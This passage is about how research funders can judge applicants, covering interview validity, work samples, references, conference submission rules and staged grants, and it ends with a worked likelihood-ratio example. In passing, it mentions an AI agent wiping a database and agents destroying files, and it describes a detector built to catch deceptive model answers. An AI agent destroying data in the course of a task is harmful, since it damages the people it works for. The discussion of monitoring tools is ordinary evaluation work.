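The estimates fell because an earlier statistical correction had been too large. People who already have a job vary less than the people who apply for it, so a correlation measured among employees can understate a method's validity. Earlier researchers based their correction for this on studies that had tested applicants. But about 80% of the studies had tested current employees, and employers had rarely used the method in question to hire them. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation"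 versus "Conservative Estimation"*, call the new ranking flawed and misleading. They argue that a method may now rank higher only because its studies included a wider range of people. The dispute affects whether work samples rank above structured interviews, but both sets of estimates put structured interviews above unstructured ones and years of experience last.

These figures are for ordinary jobs, and research performance is harder to measure. Even the best method in the table is only moderately better than chance at choosing between two candidates, so a funder should use more than one. When Sackett and colleagues tried every combination of five common methods, the average validity was 0.47.

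### A technical conversation

Three questions work for almost any project: what would change your mind about the main claim, which result surprised you, and what did you try that failed? People who ran their own experiments usually remember failures that never reached the paper, whereas anyone could say "we'd like more data and larger models." An applicant might say that an early version of a deception detector had only learned to recognize long answers, because the deceptive answers in the training data were longer. The reviewer can then ask how the applicant noticed, and look for the resulting change in the code's history.

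Applicants can rehearse with an LLM or read its suggestions off a screen during the call. A question about something new is harder to prepare for. For example, the reviewer could propose removing the longest answers from the test set, ask how the detection rate will change, and run the test during the call. A wrong prediction shouldn't count against applicants who can make sense of the result.

Fortnow (2026), in *Reading Messy Proofs*, recalls a conversation of this kind from 1985. As a new graduate student, Fortnow had spent many hours on a handwritten proof and felt sure of every step. The adviser, Michael Sipser, asked for the intuition behind it, and Fortnow had none. The question showed that Fortnow had checked the proof without understanding it. It would have been a poor test of promise, though, since Fortnow went on to a long career in the field and understood the result years later,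 while co-writing a different proof of it. A reviewer should therefore ask mainly about the applicant's own work, and should not dismiss someone for one bad answer.

### Work samples

A work sample is a short task that resembles the job. For example, a funder could give shortlisted applicants a small evaluation script with a hidden mistake and two hours to work out why its result is misleading. Sackett and colleagues found that methods that sample the job tend to predict performance better than tests of general traits such as personality.

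AI agents can now do many such tasks unaided, so a finished submission may show only which model the applicant used. Banning AI would make the task unlike the job, so the funder can allow it and spend 20 minutes afterwards asking why the applicant accepted one of the model's suggestions and rejected another. Two hours of work still reveals little about whether somebody chooses good problems or keeps going when a project stalls. The task also takes applicants' time, which a funder should pay for.

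### References from users of the work

An LLM can write a glowing reference, but the referee still risks their own reputation by sending it. In a column for Knowledge at Wharton, Kessler, a Wharton professor, describes an experiment he ran with Sara Heller on recommendation letters for young people from a New York City summer jobs programme. The researchers randomly chose who would be eligible for a letter, and supervisors then picked which of them deserved one. Receiving a letter raised earnings by an estimated 4.9% over four years. Recipients also found jobs faster and stayed in them longer, which suggests that the letters led to better job matches as well as making recipients more appealing to employers.

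Academic references may be less informative. Fortnow (2026) says in *How Will We Judge?* that computer scientists tend to write the most positive letter they can without lying, and that many letters now seem to be AI-generated. A funder can avoid much of this by asking referees for facts, as the O-1 rules do.

Applicants may not think to offer a referee who has used their work. In the New York study, only 41% of the young people who had a letter included it when Kessler invited them to apply for a short-term job. An application form should therefore ask for such a referee directly.

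### How theoretical computer science is adapting

STOC received about 800 submissions a year in 2025 and 2026. For 2027 it limits each author to five submissions, shows reviewers the authors' names and posts every submission publicly. It also requires a video for each paper in which an author explains it. Authors and reviewers may use LLMs if they disclose it. Because the papers are public, reviewers can give them to a model without breaching confidentiality. The organizers call these policies experiments.

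The limit did not keep numbers down. STOC's public list has 1,665 submissions, more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the organizers had thought likely. The total might have been higher without the limit, but a cap on each author cannot stop growth in the number of authors. ICLR received about 60,000 submissions for 2027, three times as many as the year before. It allows 20 papers per author, but only one from anyone who has never published at a major AI conference.

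The videos last 20 to 30 minutes and are for reviewers only. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require an author to appear on screen and explain the key ideas and the main difficulties. AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk. Production quality doesn't count, and reviewers don't have to watch. However, they may reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits. Reviewers could therefore reject a correct proof because its author is a nervous speaker. A recording is also a weaker test than a conversation, since an author can read out an LLM-written script and nobody can interrupt with a question.

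A group of theory faculty has proposed two rules for hiring, which Fortnow quotes. Committees would consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, and any number of earlier ones. They would also test how thoroughly candidates understand those works, for example in a "chalk talk" at a blackboard or a more mathematical interview. The exemption for earlier papers favours people with long records, so a funder that wants to find newcomers might leave it out.

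European funders already do something similar. Huiberts reports in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that the main German and Dutch research funders judge an applicant's record on the few publications they attach, and that the European Research Council accepts up to ten. A three-paper limit removes the reward for volume, because a new paper helps only if it is better than the applicant's third best. The rule works only if somebody reads the papers. When Fortnow chaired a department and asked candidates for a single paper, it wasn't clear that anyone always read it.

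FOCS, STOC's sister conference, has not yet decided on its own changes. *FOCS community survey* (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, 2026) is open for responses until 4 January 2027.

### Small first grants

A small grant lets a funder watch the applicant do the work. It needs a deliverable that an outsider could recognize as finished, such as "detection rates on two models not used to develop the tool, with the raw outputs, by 1 March", rather than "progress on monitoring".

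The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report includes both staged and small grants. Josh Jacobson asked for $106,000 for a year's research on practical ways to protect people's safety and productivity. The committee paid half and made the rest depend on a satisfactory progress report after six months. Marc-Everin Carauleanu, whom none of the fund's managers knew and who had little track record in AI safety, received $2,491 to write about what the evolution of altruism might teach alignment researchers. Evan Hubinger, who recommended the grant, liked the proposal and had spoken to the applicant. The small sum also made the grant slightly easier to approve.

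Staging fails when the funder does not look at what the earlier money produced. Oliver Habryka recommended another grant to AI Safety Camp, a training programme, though he had received little evidence about how its last two camps had gone. Daniel Eth was more careful with a renewal for the independent researcher Tegan McCaslin, basing it mainly on the two reports that earlier grants had paid for. Eth had read one and skimmed the other, and noted that both drew on very few data points.

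Short grants also push people towards work they can finish in two months, and researchers who cannot count on the next payment may take another job. A funder can reduce this problem by setting the second payment aside in advance and promising a decision within a week or two of receiving the deliverable.

### The grant to John Wentworth

In the same round, the Long-Term Future Fund gave $35,000 to John Wentworth, an independent researcher who had published many articles on the AI Alignment Forum, to test the natural abstraction hypothesis. This is the idea that people's concepts reflect features of the world so natural that a trained AI model would probably learn similar concepts. Four of the fund's six managers gave the application the highest possible score, one gave it a lower score, and one did not score it.

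Hubinger had read Wentworth's posts and thought understanding abstractions would help people work out what happens inside AI models. Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which specialized in this kind of theory, also rated the work highly. Hubinger would have supported the grant even without finding the project exciting, because researchers who have done good work should have "a sort of tenure" to follow their own ideas. Hubinger did not mention journal articles, citation counts or degrees when explaining the grant.

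Adam Gleave, the manager assessing Adam Shimi's move from distributed computing into AI safety, did not know distributed computing well enough to judge Shimi's earlier papers. He could only go by their citations and venues, noting that they had just six citations but had appeared in reasonable conferences. He therefore relied mainly on Shimi's more recent writing about AI.

Wentworth kept working on the hypothesis and later developed a theory of "natural latents" with David Lorell. In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long review of the research programme on the Alignment Forum. They found that several of its key claims still lacked theoretical support and that it had produced few experiments. So the grant supported ideas that other researchers thought worth examining in detail, but the testing it was meant to fund had made less progress. Wentworth already had admirers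 among the fund's advisers, so the case is weak evidence of how well the same managers would have judged a stranger.

### Who loses out

References favour applicants who already have connections in the field. A funder can offset this by finding its own reader, for example by paying a specialist for two hours to try the applicant's code. Rules that limit volume can also affect newcomers most, as ICLR's one-paper limit does. In its *Call for Papers*, STOC asked authors to post on arXiv, where first-time authors need an endorsement, but let anyone request an exception.

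Live conversations are harder for people working in a second language, and interviewers may mistake slow or awkward speech for poor understanding. Sending the main questions two days ahead, allowing notes and scoring only the content of the answers should help. The applicant could also type the answers in a live chat, which still allows follow-up questions.

*Autism and the Case Against Job Interviews* argues that interviews disadvantage autistic candidates and, when the employer also uses work simulations, often add too little to justify this. It relies on the 1998 estimates. Newer estimates make structured interviews look more useful by comparison, but an autistic applicant may still do badly in one for reasons unrelated to research.

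Replacing interviews with tasks might not be fairer. In the US data that Sackett and colleagues compiled, Black candidates scored on average 0.67 standard deviations below White candidates on work samples, and 0.23 below on structured interviews. Practice can improve work-sample scores, so a funder should publish an example task with a marked answer. It could also let applicants choose between a conversation and a task, and have someone who hasn't seen their names score the written part.

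### One application from start to finish

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An independent researcher asks for $60,000 to spend six months extending a tool that raises an alert when an AI agent is about to destroy data. The application lists three Zenodo deposits, twelve citations, a provisional patent application, a self-rated TRL of 6 and working code. The reviewer wants to know whether the applicant is strong, meaning the funded project would produce substantive work. If 5% of applicants are strong, the starting odds are 1 to 19.

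The list has six entries besides the code. Suppose each appears on 34% of strong applications and 26% of others, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. Multiplying the six ratios gives about 5, which would raise the chance that the applicant is strong from 5% to 21%.

That calculation is wrong, because an applicant who has one of these markers is much more likely to have the others. Suppose that some applicants are collectors, who hold each marker 90% of the time, and that everyone else holds each one 10% of the time. Collectors make up 30% of strong applicants and 20% of the rest. These assumptions produce the same rates for a single marker:

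strong applicants: (0.3 × 0.9) + (0.7 × 0.1) = 0.34

other applicants: (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.1) = 0.26.

Someone with all six markers is almost certainly a collector, so the likelihood ratio for the whole set is the ratio for being a collector, 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. This raises the chance only to 7%, and a seventh marker would add almost nothing.

The reviewer now makes five direct checks. The rates in the table apply to applicants with the same results on all earlier checks, so these ratios can be multiplied.

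| Evidence (illustrative) | Finding | Strong applicants with this finding | Others with this finding | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the applicant is strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six markers | All present | | | 1.5 | 7% |
| Claim and references | The claim is testable and the sources support it | 90% | 30% | 3 | 19% |
| Code | It reproduces the main result | 80% | 20% | 4 | 49% |
| Missing baseline | Against a simple rule, the tool's lead falls from 20 points to 6 | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 32% |
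| Reference | An outside team used the tool and found a real problem | 40% | 10% | 4 | 65% |
| Conversation | The applicant explains the smaller lead and predicts a new result | 60% | 30% | 2 | 79% |

The paper compared the tool with a weak alternative. When the reviewer compares it with a rule that blocks every delete command, most of the tool's advantage disappears. The reviewer then finds better evidence in the twelve citations. Six come from the three deposits citing one another, and five only list the work. The last is from a team the applicant has never met, which ran the tool on stored records of its own agents. One of the team's engineers confirms by phone that the tool caught an agent wiping a database, and adds that the applicant fixed a bug within two days. A test on stored records puts the tool at TRL 5, so the reviewer corrects the rating.

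The reviewer sends the main questions two days before the conversation. The applicant admits that the simple rule should have been in the paper, and explains that most of the test cases used the delete command, which the rule catches easily. The applicant predicts that the tool's lead will be much larger on cases where an agent destroys a file by overwriting it. The reviewer writes 40 such cases with an AI model's help and runs both methods on them, and the lead grows to 25 points.

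The final 79% depends heavily on guesses. If the reviewer halved the ratio for each of the four favourable checks, the result would be 19%. Because of that uncertainty, the reviewer proposes paying in stages. The first $12,000 would fund two months of work, in which the applicant would build a public set of 500 overwriting cases and report how the tool and the simple rule perform on two new models. The other $48,000 would follow if the applicant delivers.

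Suppose that 90% of strong applicants would deliver, and 25% of the others. The expected amount spent on an applicant who is not strong is then:

everything at once: 21% × $60,000 = $12,600

in two stages: 21% × ($12,000 + 25% × $48,000) = $5,040.

Staging saves about $7,600 on average, but it has an 8% chance (79% × 10%) of cutting off a strong applicant who misses the deadline. Paying everything at once would be better if the funder valued the rest of a strong project at more than about $95,000 beyond its remaining cost. This funder puts the value lower and approves the first $12,000. If the applicant delivers, the chance they are strong rises to 93%. If they miss the deadline, the reviewer will ask what happened before deciding whether to pay the rest.
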